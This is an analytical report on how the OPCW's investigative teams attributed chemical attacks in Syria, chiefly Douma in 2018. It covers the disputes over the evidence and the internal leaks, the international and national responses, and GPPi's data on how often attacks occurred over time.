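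Bleach would be an obvious way to fake a chlorine attack, so the IIT looked for compounds that bleach does not produce. Chlorine attaches to chemicals called phenols in concrete, paint and fabric. Bleach can add up to three chlorine atoms to a phenol, but scientists have not documented it adding a fourth. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in paint and a pillow cover near the bedroom cylinder. Some pesticides contain this compound, but always alongside a five-chlorine compound that the laboratories did not find. Conifer wood from both buildings also contained a pair of markers that chlorine gas produces by itself but bleach produces only in combination with hydrochloric acid.

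The concrete is the weakest of these samples, because a third party collected it on 8 April, before the FFM arrived. The IIT reconstructed its chain of custody, but a sceptic could reasonably give the sample less weight. The FFM itself collected the paint, the pillow cover and the wood, so the case for chlorine gas does not depend on the concrete. Russia told the UN in May 2019 it did not dispute that the cylinders may have contained chlorine gas. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the cylinders got there and whether the gas killed the victims.

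The IIT also had observations of five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase, 32 km away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and of at least five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. (There is a small inconsistency, because the IIT wrote elsewhere that no helicopters had flown from Dumayr between 17:40 and 19:04.) The observations are better evidence of which airbase the helicopters used than the IIT later had for Kafr Zeita. But the IIT again ruled out a Russian helicopter mainly because it had no conclusive information that one was involved.

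### Did somebody place the cylinders by hand?

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group critical of the OPCW's work in Syria, published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson concluded that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them. The IIT received the assessment in 2019 and answered its main arguments in 2023.

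The rooftop cylinder had made a hole in the concrete but had not gone all the way through. In Henderson's simulations, a cylinder dropped from at least 500 metres went all the way through, so Henderson thought somebody had put it in an existing crater. The IIT's experts replied that Henderson had given no reason for the 500-metre minimum. They estimated an impact speed of about 55 metres per second if the cylinder hit the rooftop directly, which corresponds to a drop of about 175 metres. Without air resistance, a cylinder falling 500 metres hits with nearly three times as much energy as one falling 175 metres, so Henderson's result is evidence against a high drop but doesn't rule out a low one.

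Another problem with the IIT's account is that the helicopter would have had to fly low. Russia said that Syrian helicopters stayed at 2,000 metres or higher over towns to avoid gunfire. The IIT replied that the helicopters could operate at up to 1,000 metres and that the attack came after sunset, when they were harder to see. But the sun had set at 18:59, only 11 minutes before the earliest time the IIT gave for the attack. In its first report, the IIT had suggested that helicopters reduced the risk of daytime flights by staying at about 4,000 metres. A low flight is plausible during a major offensive, but the IIT inferred the height from the damage.

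Henderson also could not see how the bedroom cylinder had passed through the roof with its valve intact. The IIT's experts estimated that the cylinder and its metal cradle were originally 167.5 cm long, slightly longer than the 166 cm hole. The impact bent the fins and tore the cradle, which shortened the assembly to about 150 cm. This answers the objection about size well.

The cylinder's final position on the bed is harder to explain. The bed was not directly under the hole, and the cylinder pointed in the opposite direction from when it hit the roof. The IIT's experts proposed that the cylinder turned as it came through, struck the floor slowly and bounced onto the bed. They considered this possible, and damage to a shower unit was consistent with it. They found no clear mark of a bounce on the floor, though debris may have hidden minor damage. The IIT fairly pointed out that the cylinder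 was no less likely to land on the bed than anywhere else in the room, but this shows only that it could have bounced there.

The theory that someone placed the cylinders by hand has bigger problems. A cylinder landing on its side needed a speed of at least 50 metres per second to break through the bedroom roof. One pushed from the taller building next door would have fallen at most 16 metres and reached about 18 metres per second. Anyone staging the attack would therefore have had to find or make a suitable hole in each building, and the IIT found that the damage did not match the effects of explosives or tools such as crowbars. The stagers would also have had to carry two assemblies, each weighing nearly 300 kg when full, up several flights of stairs during heavy bombardment without anyone recording it. The chemical evidence suggests that both cylinders released chlorine where they lay,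 which counts against the stagers having carried up lighter, empty ones.

An air drop is considerably more likely, though the physical evidence is weaker than at Kafr Zeita, where the OPCW had the cylinder. In 2018 Syria told the OPCW that it was keeping the Douma cylinders in a secure place to investigate who had used them. In July 2021 it reported that an air strike had destroyed them the month before, and it never shared the results of its investigation. Without the cylinders, the IIT had to use photographs, measurements and samples of the remnants.

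### Could chlorine have killed so quickly?

The other major objection comes from toxicologists. In June 2018 OPCW staff consulted German military experts about the victims. Maté, a journalist who supports the dissenting inspectors, describes the meeting in *'Highly Protected'* (2026), using leaked documents. He writes that the experts ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. Victims had apparently collapsed at once in piles in the middle of two rooms, failed to escape and foamed rapidly at the mouth and nose. According to the then head of the OPCW's laboratory, the experts also raised the possibility of a staged attack. The FFM's final report did not mention the consultation.

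In 2023 the IIT gave a different explanation for the same observations. Two independent computer models of the gas showed that escape from the third-floor apartments was almost certainly impossible after about 20 seconds, and from the second floor after 60. Within three minutes the gas had reached lethal levels on every floor. The IIT put the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and anything above 400 kills within minutes. It attributed the foam to acids that chlorine forms in moist tissue.

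The victims' movements also matter to the dispute. Many people were in the basement, sheltering from bombs. Because chlorine sinks, the usual advice was to go upstairs when gas arrived, but this time the gas was coming from the roof. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias told the UN Security Council that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay", as quoted in UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

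Maté objects that the IIT limited its toxicologist to selected witness accounts and that the toxicologist did not address the foam. The first part is wrong, because the IIT stated that the toxicologist also assessed videos, photographs and medical literature. The second part has some basis, because the IIT gave its own explanation of the foam, and the conclusion it attributed to the toxicologist concerns the accounts of victims and medical staff. The IIT's section on symptoms also does not mention the German experts or explain why they might have been mistaken. It lists contracted pupils, a typical sign of nerve-agent poisoning, without explaining how chlorine would cause them. Laboratories found no nerve agent in the victims' blood or at the scene, so the contracted pupils do not point to a different weapon, but they remain unexplained.

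The IIT considered whether somebody had brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere. Rescuers carried out bodies in full rigor mortis in the early hours of 8 April, so the IIT concluded that the victims had died at most 9 to 16 hours earlier. This timing rules out people who had been dead for days, but not people killed elsewhere on 7 April. The absence of visible wounds makes conventional bombing an unlikely cause of death. Anyone who rejects chlorine has to explain what else killed 43 people without leaving visible wounds or traces of another poison, and the dissenters have not established another cause.

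### The complaint that findings were suppressed

Brendan Whelan, a chemical weapons inspector on the Douma mission, wrote most of the first draft of its interim report. According to Maté, senior officials tried to replace the draft with a version that falsely claimed evidence of chemical weapons use, and Whelan stopped them by protesting in an email. The OPCW says Whelan voiced concerns but then confirmed in writing that the drafters agreed with the interim report released in July 2018. Both accounts could be true if the protest led to a version that Whelan accepted.

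*Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), from Al-Bab, a website critical of the dissenters, reports that the original draft had more than 100 pages and the published interim report had 34. The draft gave a "non chemical-related incident" as one possible explanation for the deaths, but did not rule out a chemical attack. Whelan presented the complaint to a sympathetic panel under the name "Alex", and WikiLeaks then published a series of internal documents, starting in November 2019.

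Henderson told a UN meeting that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place (United Nations, 2020). The OPCW replied that the FFM did most of its analysis in the seven months after Whelan left in August 2018, and that Henderson had also stopped supporting the mission by then. The later analysis is a good reason for the final report to differ from the team's early views, but it does not explain why the FFM left out the toxicologists it had consulted while Whelan was still there.

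Arias said the FFM left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the FFM's mandate (quoted by SABC News). This is not very convincing, because whether the cylinders fell or somebody placed them also helps determine whether there was an attack at all, and the FFM had hired three outside experts to study their impact. A simpler reason would have been that the assessment was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the FFM published its report.

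After the leaks, the OPCW opened an inquiry led by its Deputy Director-General, Odette Melono, with two external investigators (Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). The investigators interviewed 29 people and concluded that Henderson and Whelan, called Inspectors A and B in OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), had both deliberately broken confidentiality rules. Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing highly protected files after being told not to contact outsiders. Whelan had kept discussing protected information with staff after he left. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the Working Group.

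Arias said the two were "not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were wrong, but the inquiry had not tested those conclusions. Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked the Secretariat 11 questions in a *Note Verbal* (2020). The replies to five of them show how narrow the OPCW's public defence was.

| Syria's question | The Secretariat's reply |
|---|---|
| Why did the OPCW not address the content of the leaked documents? | The inquiry's purpose was to find breaches of confidentiality, not to assess the content |
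| Why did the OPCW say Henderson was not on the FFM team, when a notice of April 2018 listed him? | Only Inspector B was a member; no comment on the notice |
| Would the OPCW release its outside experts' engineering reports with the names removed? | No answer; the OPCW had properly authorised sharing information with the experts |
| Did only one person who had gone to Douma, a paramedic, belong to the core team that wrote the final report? | No answer |
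| Did a US delegation brief the team on 5 July 2018? | Neither confirmed nor denied; the Executive Council had asked states to share information with the FFM |

Syria had an obvious interest in asking these questions, but several were reasonable. The Secretariat could have released the engineering reports without identifying any witnesses.

In late 2025 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff disputes at many international bodies, ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured Whelan. It awarded Whelan 20,000 euros in damages, out of the 350,000 sought. Maté reports that the tribunal told the OPCW to withdraw its decision. According to Al-Bab, the order apparently covers the inquiry's report, which was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026. The tribunal did not consider what had happened in Douma, so Whelan's supporters were wrong to treat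 the ruling as proof of a staged attack. However, the ruling does undermine the inquiry on which the OPCW had based much of its public response.

The OPCW also made a new admission in a filing in the case, which Maté quotes. It stated that Whelan's letters to Arias contained information from toxicology experts that "was not included in the Final Report". This confirms the omission but does not show that the experts were right about chlorine. The OPCW has still not publicly explained why it left their opinion out.

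### The Russian and Syrian campaign

Russian officers visited the building with the rooftop cylinder on 9 April 2018, and Russia's defence ministry announced that its representatives had found no victims and no sign of chemical weapons. Russia and Syria later maintained that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. Syria also suspected that chemical weapons had been made in a warehouse in Douma. The FFM inspected the warehouse at Syria's request and found chemicals for making explosives, but no sign of chemical weapons production.

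Maxim Grigoriev, head of the Foundation for the Study of Democracy, presented a rival investigation at the UN meeting where Henderson's statement was heard. Al-Bab suggests that Russia had seen Henderson's assessment before it leaked, because a Russian letter of 26 April 2019 made very similar points about the cylinders. That is possible, but two people studying the same photographs could also have raised the same objections independently.

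When the IIT asked Syria and Russia for evidence, Syria did not reply. Russia answered in February 2022 that the decision behind the IIT was unlawful, and supplied no evidence. Governments confident that the attack was a hoax had good reason to share what they knew, though their failure to do so doesn't prove that the attack was real. Syria's foreign ministry then rejected the 2023 report for lacking "scientific proof" (Al Jazeera, *Syria 'totally rejects' watchdog report on 2018 chemical attack*).

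In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wifi network from a car park beside its headquarters. Arias said it was not the first attack of this kind. The OPCW was working on both Douma and the Salisbury poisoning at the time, and Al-Bab's account does not establish which files the officers wanted.

A day later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on Salisbury. He said the laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and suggested that BZ had poisoned the victims. The laboratory had detected BZ, but the OPCW explained a few days later that it came from a control sample meant to test the laboratory's work. Lavrov could make the claim sound convincing because outsiders had no access to the full report.

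### What the OPCW needed to keep secret

The OPCW had good reasons to protect its sources. The IIT received reliable indications that medical staff, rescuers and others who knew about the Douma attack had faced threats and coercion. Some people leaving the city destroyed evidence or left it behind because they feared searches and retaliation. The IIT did not approach potential witnesses if it thought contact would endanger them. The OPCW also withholds the names of outside experts to protect them from interference.

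But the FFM withheld much more than was needed to protect its witnesses. According to *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a critique of its methods, the FFM combined all testimony into a single account without analysing discrepancies, and considered no competing explanation. Outsiders could not check how serious the discrepancies were without the witness statements, which the OPCW could not safely publish. It could still have summarised the statements, along with the toxicologists' opinion and the reasons for rejecting that opinion. The public learned about the main disagreements from leaks, and had to wait until January 2023 for a detailed reply to Henderson.

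The IIT's report was much easier to check because it gave the dimensions of the hole and the cylinder assembly, the estimated speeds and drop heights, and the place where each important sample was taken. An engineer can use these figures to test the IIT's argument, and a careful reader can find weak points such as the bounce onto the bed. The public still cannot examine the witness statements or learn the names of the four alleged perpetrators the IIT identified, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. A court could test some of that evidence while protecting witnesses, because the OPCW shares its information with the IIIM.

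The change of government in Damascus may make further checks possible. If Dumayr's flight records survive, investigators could compare them with the observations from 7 April. The records from Hama were incomplete, though, and Dumayr's may be too, so the absence of a flight from them would prove little. Engineers could also examine the two roofs if the buildings are still standing.

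## What happened to Syria after it was named

The JIM and the IIT could only report their findings. The Security Council, the OPCW's member states, individual governments and courts decided whether the Syrian government faced any consequences. The table lists the main votes on penalties and demands. The last column shows the time between each vote and the latest government attack that the text relied on.

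| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2016 | Executive Council | Condemnation and regular inspections of two research sites | 28–4–9 | 1 year 8 months |
| 28 February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions | 9–3–3 (vetoed) | 1 year 11 months |
| 9 July 2020 | Executive Council | 90 days to declare remaining weapons | 29–3–9 | 3 years 3 months |
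| 21 April 2021 | Conference | Suspension of three rights | 87–15–34 | 4 years 1 month |
| 30 November 2023 | Conference | Recommended trade limits and legal assistance | 69–10–45 | 5 years 8 months |

### The Security Council's promise

The Security Council had promised in resolution 2118 to impose Chapter VII measures if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria, and it repeated the promise in resolution 2235. France, the United Kingdom and the United States asked the council to impose those measures after the JIM blamed government forces for the chlorine attacks on Talmenes, Qmenas and Sarmin.

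Their draft listed 11people and 10 entities for sanctions, according to Security Council Report. It would have frozen their assets, banned the individuals from travelling, and placed an embargo on arms and on chlorine intended for weapons. It would also have restricted helicopter sales to the government, consistent with the JIM's finding that helicopters had dropped the barrel bombs. A sanctions committee could have added more names later. The sponsors also wanted the council to state that those responsible should face an independent and impartial tribunal (United Nations, 2017).

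The draft received nine votes in favour on 28 February 2017, the minimum for adoption, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against, while Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained, according to UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017). China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said it was too early for a final conclusion because investigations were still going on, according to the news report *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*. The JIM still had work to do, but it had finished investigating these three attacks four months earlier.

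The Russian Foreign Ministry gave its reasons in *Foreign Ministry statement in connection with the UN Security Council vote* (2017). It said that the JIM's reports contained no reliable facts, that the JIM's findings did not support the list of names, and that sanctions would endanger the peace talks that had just resumed in Geneva. The ministry dismissed the evidence against both the Islamic State and Damascus, so Nikki Haley was not quite right when she later told the council that Russia had faulted the JIM only for blaming Syria.

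The complaint about the list has some merit. The JIM had traced helicopter flights to two airbases but had never named a person, so the sponsors must have used other information to choose the 11 individuals. But rather than offer to accept the embargo without the list, Russia called the whole concept of the draft unacceptable.

By early 2017 the council had the attribution it needed to act on its promise, but the vetoes stopped it. It also imposed no sanctions after the later findings against the Assad government.

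### The first response in The Hague

The OPCW's Executive Council had already acted on the JIM's findings three months before the veto. The Council normally works by consensus, but supporters of a decision proposed by Spain forced a vote. The decision passed with 28 votes, the minimum it needed. China, Iran, Russia and Sudan opposed it, according to Solar Daily.

The Council condemned the attacks and put Syria's weapons programme on the agenda of all its future sessions. It also ordered two inspections a year at each of the Barzah and Jamrayah sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the Syrian agency behind the chemical weapons programme. Inspectors were to have access to every room and take samples. The Council also instructed the Secretariat to inspect the places that the JIM had linked to the attacks, once security allowed (OPCW, 2016). In June 2017, the Director-General reported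 on the first visits in OPCW's *First Inspections at the Barzah and Jamrayah* (2017).

The Russian Foreign Ministry exaggerated when it described this decision as sanctions. Syria had to accept intrusive inspections, but it lost only some secrecy. The inspections depended directly on attribution, because the Council acted on the JIM's reports and used them to choose some of the sites.

The Council demanded that Syria correct its declaration but set no deadline. This mattered because the Conference can suspend a member for ignoring a Council request only if the member fails to act "within the specified time".

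### Ninety days

The Council set a deadline on 9 July 2020, three months after the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* gives the vote as 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, so the decision passed with one vote to spare. Syria had 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah
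- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had
- resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration.

OPCW inspectors had been finding gaps in that declaration since 2014, and Syria had repeatedly amended it in response. The IIT's finding made it much harder to treat the gaps as paperwork errors. If the air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, Syria had either kept some of its old stock or made more. The Conference later concluded that the attacks showed "by direct implication" that Syria had not declared and destroyed everything. This reasoning is much stronger for sarin than for chlorine, which Syria could lawfully keep for civilian use.

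On 20 July the Director-General wrote to Damascus to explain what Syria had to do. The OPCW was still waiting for a reply when the UN wrote to the Security Council (United Nations, 2020). On 14 October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of the three things required. Under its own decision, the OPCW Executive Council then had to recommend action to the Conference.

### The suspension and what it took away

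France submitted a draft to the Conference in November 2020 with the support of 46 delegations, and the Conference adopted it on 21 April 2021. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists every state that voted. Fifteen states voted against the draft, including Russia, China and Iran, compared with 24 that voted against creating the attribution mandate in 2018. India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa abstained.

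Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* reports the Syrian foreign ministry's complaint that only 45 per cent of the OPCW's members had voted in favour. That figure was correct, but the draft needed only 68 of the 102 votes cast and received 87.

In *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the OPCW's Conference took away Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, stand for election to the Council, and hold office in any OPCW body. Syria remained a member because the OPCW has no power to expel one, as Syria Direct explains. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons.

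The suspension had little practical effect on Syria. Syria had one vote among 193, and its allies could still speak and vote in its favor. When the Conference next voted on measures against Syria, in 2023, the proposal won by 69 votes to 10, so a Syrian vote against it would not have changed the result. The suspension cost Syria no money and did not penalize the officers who had ordered or carried out the attacks. Its main effect, which is difficult to measure, was on Syria's standing, since no member had ever lost its rights before.

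Members probably would not have suspended Syria's rights without the IIT. They had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they suspended its rights only after the IIT reported, a year later. Other things had also changed, including the use of a nerve agent in Salisbury, but the Council based its demands on the Ltamenah attacks, and the Conference described all three in detail, including which air force brigade carried out two of them.

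The IIT's second report, on Saraqib, came out nine days before the vote. Syria Direct suggests it added to the pressure for sanctions. It may have influenced a few governments, but the draft was already five months old, and the Conference condemned only the Ltamenah attacks by name.

### The measures of 2023

By November 2023 Syria had still not met any of the demands from 2020. The Conference then used a stronger part of the Convention, which lets it recommend collective measures when a violation may seriously damage the treaty's purpose. Forty-eight countries submitted the proposal (OPCW, 2023). It passed on 30 November by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions (KSAT, *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote*, 2023). The suspension had received 18 more votes in favour.

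In its decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023), the OPCW's Conference recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons), equipment and technology, and that they consider further controls on scheduled chemicals and possible means of delivery. It also asked them to give as much help as possible to criminal investigations. The Director-General was to send the decision to the UN so that the General Assembly and the Security Council could consider taking action.

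These measures were only recommendations, and each member was to carry them out "in accordance with national laws". A government that wanted to keep trading with Damascus could, and the Western governments behind the decision already had their own sanctions. Controls on scheduled chemicals would not have covered chlorine, the agent used in most of the attacks.

The decision's provision for future cases will probably last longest. If the OPCW identifies any other member state as responsible for a chemical attack, the Director-General must report to the Council on transfers of scheduled chemicals to that state. This modest consequence requires no further vote. It also puts some pressure on suppliers, who would have to explain their sales.

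The decision drew on the findings of both the JIM and the IIT. The most recent attack in those findings, at Douma, had taken place more than five and a half years earlier.

### How Syria got its rights back

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had met all the demands of July 2020. The Assad government fell in December 2024 without meeting them, and its successor inherited the obligations and the suspension.

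The new authorities cooperated, but a complete account of a secret programme would take years. Members therefore stopped requiring Syria to finish everything before it could regain its rights. On 8 October 2025 the Executive Council adopted Qatar's proposal, OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued. On 28 November the Conference let the Council restore Syria's rights, "taking into account any progress made" (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)).

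The Council restored Syria's rights and privileges by consensus on 9 July 2026, a little over five years after the suspension. Qatar and 66 other states sponsored the decision. Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, a report for Syria's state news agency, calls this the largest number of co-sponsors for any draft in the OPCW's history. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, as quoted in Taha (2026), *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

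Syria had amended its declaration on 15 June to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had hidden. But 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat raised were still unresolved at the end of June, according to Abdulghany. On the day it restored Syria's rights, the Council also approved a plan to verify the destruction of weapons-related items at Al-Qutayfah, and arrangements to monitor storage sites there and in Homs.

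Relaxing the condition was reasonable, because the new government had not carried out the attacks, and keeping it suspended until inspectors had settled every question would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy. The members gave up some leverage over the remaining 19 issues, but Syria's wish for foreign money and recognition is probably a better reason for it to cooperate than an OPCW vote was.

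The restoration provides little evidence about whether suspension works as pressure. Syria began to meet the demands only after rebels had overthrown Assad, more than three and a half years into the suspension.

The Conference stated that its 2025 decision set no precedent. The Council had said the same of the inspections it ordered in 2016. The suspension itself carries no such disclaimer, so members could cite it against another state that uses chemical weapons.

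### Sanctions by individual governments

Governments acting alone did not need to win a vote in an international body, and some moved much faster. They also relied less on the investigators.

The United States came closest to basing sanctions on an attribution report. On 12 January 2017, 22 months after the attacks on Qmenas and Sarmin, the US Treasury sanctioned 18 senior Syrian officials and explicitly tied the sanctions to the JIM's findings. But the JIM had not named these officials, so the Treasury must have identified them from its own information.

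On 24 April 2017, 20 days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the US Treasury sanctioned 271 employees of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre. The JIM did not attribute the attack to the Syrian government until six months later. The United States had already sanctioned the centre itself in 2005, before the war.

The European Union added 16 people to its Syria sanctions list in July 2017. It explained in the regulation (Council of the EU, 2017) that it did so because the Syrian government had used chemical weapons and taken part in spreading them. That explanation does not mention the JIM. The JIM's earlier findings may well have influenced the decision, but its report on Khan Shaykhun came three months later.

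These cases suggest that governments seldom need a formal finding to impose sanctions, though having one is useful. Large states have their own intelligence and can act on a lower standard of proof, but other countries then have to trust their conclusions, and Russia dismissed the American sanctions of January 2017 as unilateral. An international finding can make sanctions easier to defend, particularly for a smaller government that cannot itself investigate an attack in Syria.

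The effect of sanctions on the people listed is hard to estimate. A travel ban and a frozen bank account matter a great deal to a businessman with property in Paris, but probably much less to an air force general who keeps his money in Damascus.

The Assad government had already fallen when the IIT issued its fifth report, so it could no longer be put under pressure. In January 2026, the EU's foreign policy spokesperson responded to the report by saying the EU was ready to consider further measures. These could still affect former officials, but they would come more than nine years after the attack on Kafr Zeita.

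### Files for the courts

During the war, the JIM and the IIT had no international criminal court to which they could send a case. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in May 2014 Russia and China vetoed an attempt to refer the war to it. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created the IIIM to collect and organise evidence for prosecutors, mostly in national courts. The IIIM cannot charge or try anyone itself.

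The 2018 decision on attribution requires the OPCW to share its information with the IIIM, and the two bodies have signed a memorandum of understanding. In March 2026, the Secretariat was still reviewing material for possible transfer, according to the OPCW. It must follow the organisation's confidentiality rules, and it protects details that could identify witnesses, in line with the witnesses' consent. These safeguards are necessary, but they delay the files from reaching court and may leave parts of them unusable there.

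The underlying samples, photographs and statements are likely to be more useful to a prosecutor than the published reports, because a court needs evidence that the defence can challenge.

The best-known criminal case concerns the Ghouta attacks of August 2013, which neither the JIM nor the IIT could examine. In November 2023 French investigating judges issued arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and two generals. Without an attribution report, the case had to rest on other material, including survivors' testimony and research by Syrian and international organisations. France's highest court annulled the warrant for Assad in July 2025 because he had been a sitting head of state when the judges issued it. The judges issued a new one that month. Assad had fled to Russia by then, so the new warrant's immediate effect was mainly to limit where he could travel.

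The first French warrants came more than ten years after the attack, but they were the first legal measure over chemical weapons to threaten Assad himself with prison. No OPCW decision or draft Security Council resolution had done so.

Three non-governmental organisations filed a criminal complaint with German federal prosecutors in October 2020 about the attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun, and campaigners filed a similar one in Sweden in April 2021. Such a complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a charge. The JIM's work could help an investigation of the Khan Shaykhun attack, but prosecutors would still have to find the people responsible.

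Trials in Syria itself have become more likely. In May 2026 its representative to the OPCW, Mohammad Katoub, said the authorities had detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the weapons programme. Abdulghany reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that they included major generals on European, British and American sanctions lists. The detentions followed the change of government, and there is no sign that the sanctions or the IIT's reports led to them.

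Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, argues that a prosecutor must show that an official knew about the hidden stockpile, helped conceal it or ordered its use. Courts might infer intent from years of concealment combined with a pattern of attacks. The IIT's findings could help establish that pattern, even in a trial about an attack the IIT never investigated. He also warns that destroying the remaining weapons could damage these cases unless inspectors first document each site and preserve samples with a proper chain of custody.

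## Syrian chemical attacks and hidden weapons before and after each step

Judging whether being named changed the Syrian government's behaviour requires a record of its attacks over time. The ten attacks that the JIM and the IIT attributed to the government are too few and too selectively chosen to provide one. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend compiled the fullest record, the dataset behind *Nowhere to Hide*, at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin.

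### How GPPi built its list

By January 2019 GPPi had collected 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria and accepted 336 of them, dating from December 2012 to April 2018. By May 2020 it had accepted 349 out of 519, according to Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*. The researchers could not visit the sites, so they relied on partner organisations, international investigators, news reports and material posted online. They sorted the 336 incidents into three grades:

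- "Credibly substantiated" (124 incidents) required one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones.
- "Confirmed" (101) required two highly reliable sources or three secondary ones.
- "Comprehensively confirmed" (111) required confirmation by a competent international body, or three highly reliable independent sources.

After the UN and OPCW teams, the sources GPPi trusted most included medical charities, the White Helmets and Syrian monitoring groups. The JIM had struggled to find witnesses independent of such groups, so three sources may be less independent than they look.

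Schneider and Lütkefend attributed about 98 per cent of the attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State. They grouped the attacks by type of munition, delivery method, chemical and region, then looked for a few well-documented cases in each group that showed who used that weapon, instead of investigating every attack separately. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of incidents, because the warring parties used recognisably different munitions, but one mistaken attribution could carry over to a whole group. The dataset is also not an independent check on the JIM and the IIT, because GPPi used their findings to settle some of the well-documented cases.

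GPPi was more willing than the JIM to blame the government. It lists all five cases the JIM left undetermined as government attacks, with its highest confidence grade. The grade reflects GPPi's confidence that an attack took place as its sources described, and is not a separate score for the attacker's identity.

Later OPCW investigations supported some of GPPi's entries and cast doubt on at least one. GPPi had given its top grade to an alleged attack on Saraqib on 1 August 2016. In OPCW (2020), the FFM reported that 26 people had been registered with symptoms of exposure to an irritant, but it could not identify the substance or establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon. This does not rule out an attack, but it falls well short of comprehensive confirmation. GPPi had given lower grades to the attacks on Marea in September 2015 and Kafr Zeita in October 2016, and the IIT later confirmed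 both.

The list probably misses many attacks. Lütkefend and Schneider suspect that government forces repeatedly used chemical weapons in areas held by the Islamic State in 2016 and 2017, where few people could safely report them. Munitions that fell in fields or failed to release their gas may also have gone unnoticed. The list may also include some attacks that weren't chemical, because breathing difficulties after an ordinary explosion can look like chlorine poisoning.

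### The counts by period

The 2019 study lists every incident by date, with 328 attacks by the government and eight by the Islamic State, although its text calls Douma the government's 324th. The table divides the government's attacks by the main stages of the JIM's existence. The last two columns leave out the 121 government incidents with the lowest grade.

| Period | Months | Government attacks | Per month | Two higher grades only | Per month |
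|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 to 6 August 2015, before the JIM | 31.4 | 210 | 6.7 | 137 | 4.4 |
| 7 August 2015 to 23 August 2016, before the JIM's first findings | 12.6 | 29 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 24 August 2016 to 17 November 2017, until the mandate expired | 14.8 | 66 | 4.5 | 47 | 3.2 |
| 18 November 2017 to 7 April 2018, up to and including Douma | 4.6 | 23 | 5.0 | 12 | 2.6 |

GPPi recorded no government chemical attack between Douma and January 2019, when it completed its list. Its 2020 update added at least one attack, which took place in May 2019.

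These averages hide large swings, so it also helps to compare the 90 days before each important step with the 90 days starting on its date. For the end of the JIM's mandate, the second period starts on 18 November. Some attacks appear in more than one row because several steps came close together.

| Step | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council endorses disarmament, 27 September 2013 | 8 | 1 |
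| OPCW announces the FFM, 29 April 2014 | 25 | 19 |
| Security Council creates the JIM, 7 August 2015 | 36 | 8 |
| JIM first blames the government, 24 August 2016 | 11 | 16 |
| OPCW's Executive Council condemns the attacks, 11 November 2016 | 10 | 27 |
| US missile strike after Khan Shaykhun, 7 April 2017 | 15 | 9 |
| JIM blames the government for Khan Shaykhun, 26 October 2017 | 2 | 8 |
| JIM's mandate expires, 17 November 2017 | 1 | 12 |
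| US, British and French strikes after Douma, 14 April 2018 | 20 | 0 |

Attacks fell after the JIM's creation and rose after each of its two main findings against the government. This timing does not show that the JIM's creation or findings caused the changes, particularly because the number of attacks also varied with the course of the fighting.

### The fall in 2015

The best evidence that attribution restrained the government is the drop in attacks after the Security Council created the JIM in resolution 2235. GPPi recorded 125 government attacks in the 12 months before the resolution and 25 in the 12 months after it. Attacks in the two better-documented grades fell from 80 to nine. In the second year, the government knew that a UN-backed body had the job of naming perpetrators, but that body had not yet named anyone.

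Worse reporting is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Foreign donors had trained and equipped Syrian doctors and rescuers after the Ghouta attack, and GPPi's average confidence score rose from 1.7 to 2.1 between 2012 and 2017. If anything, better reporting should have raised the later counts.

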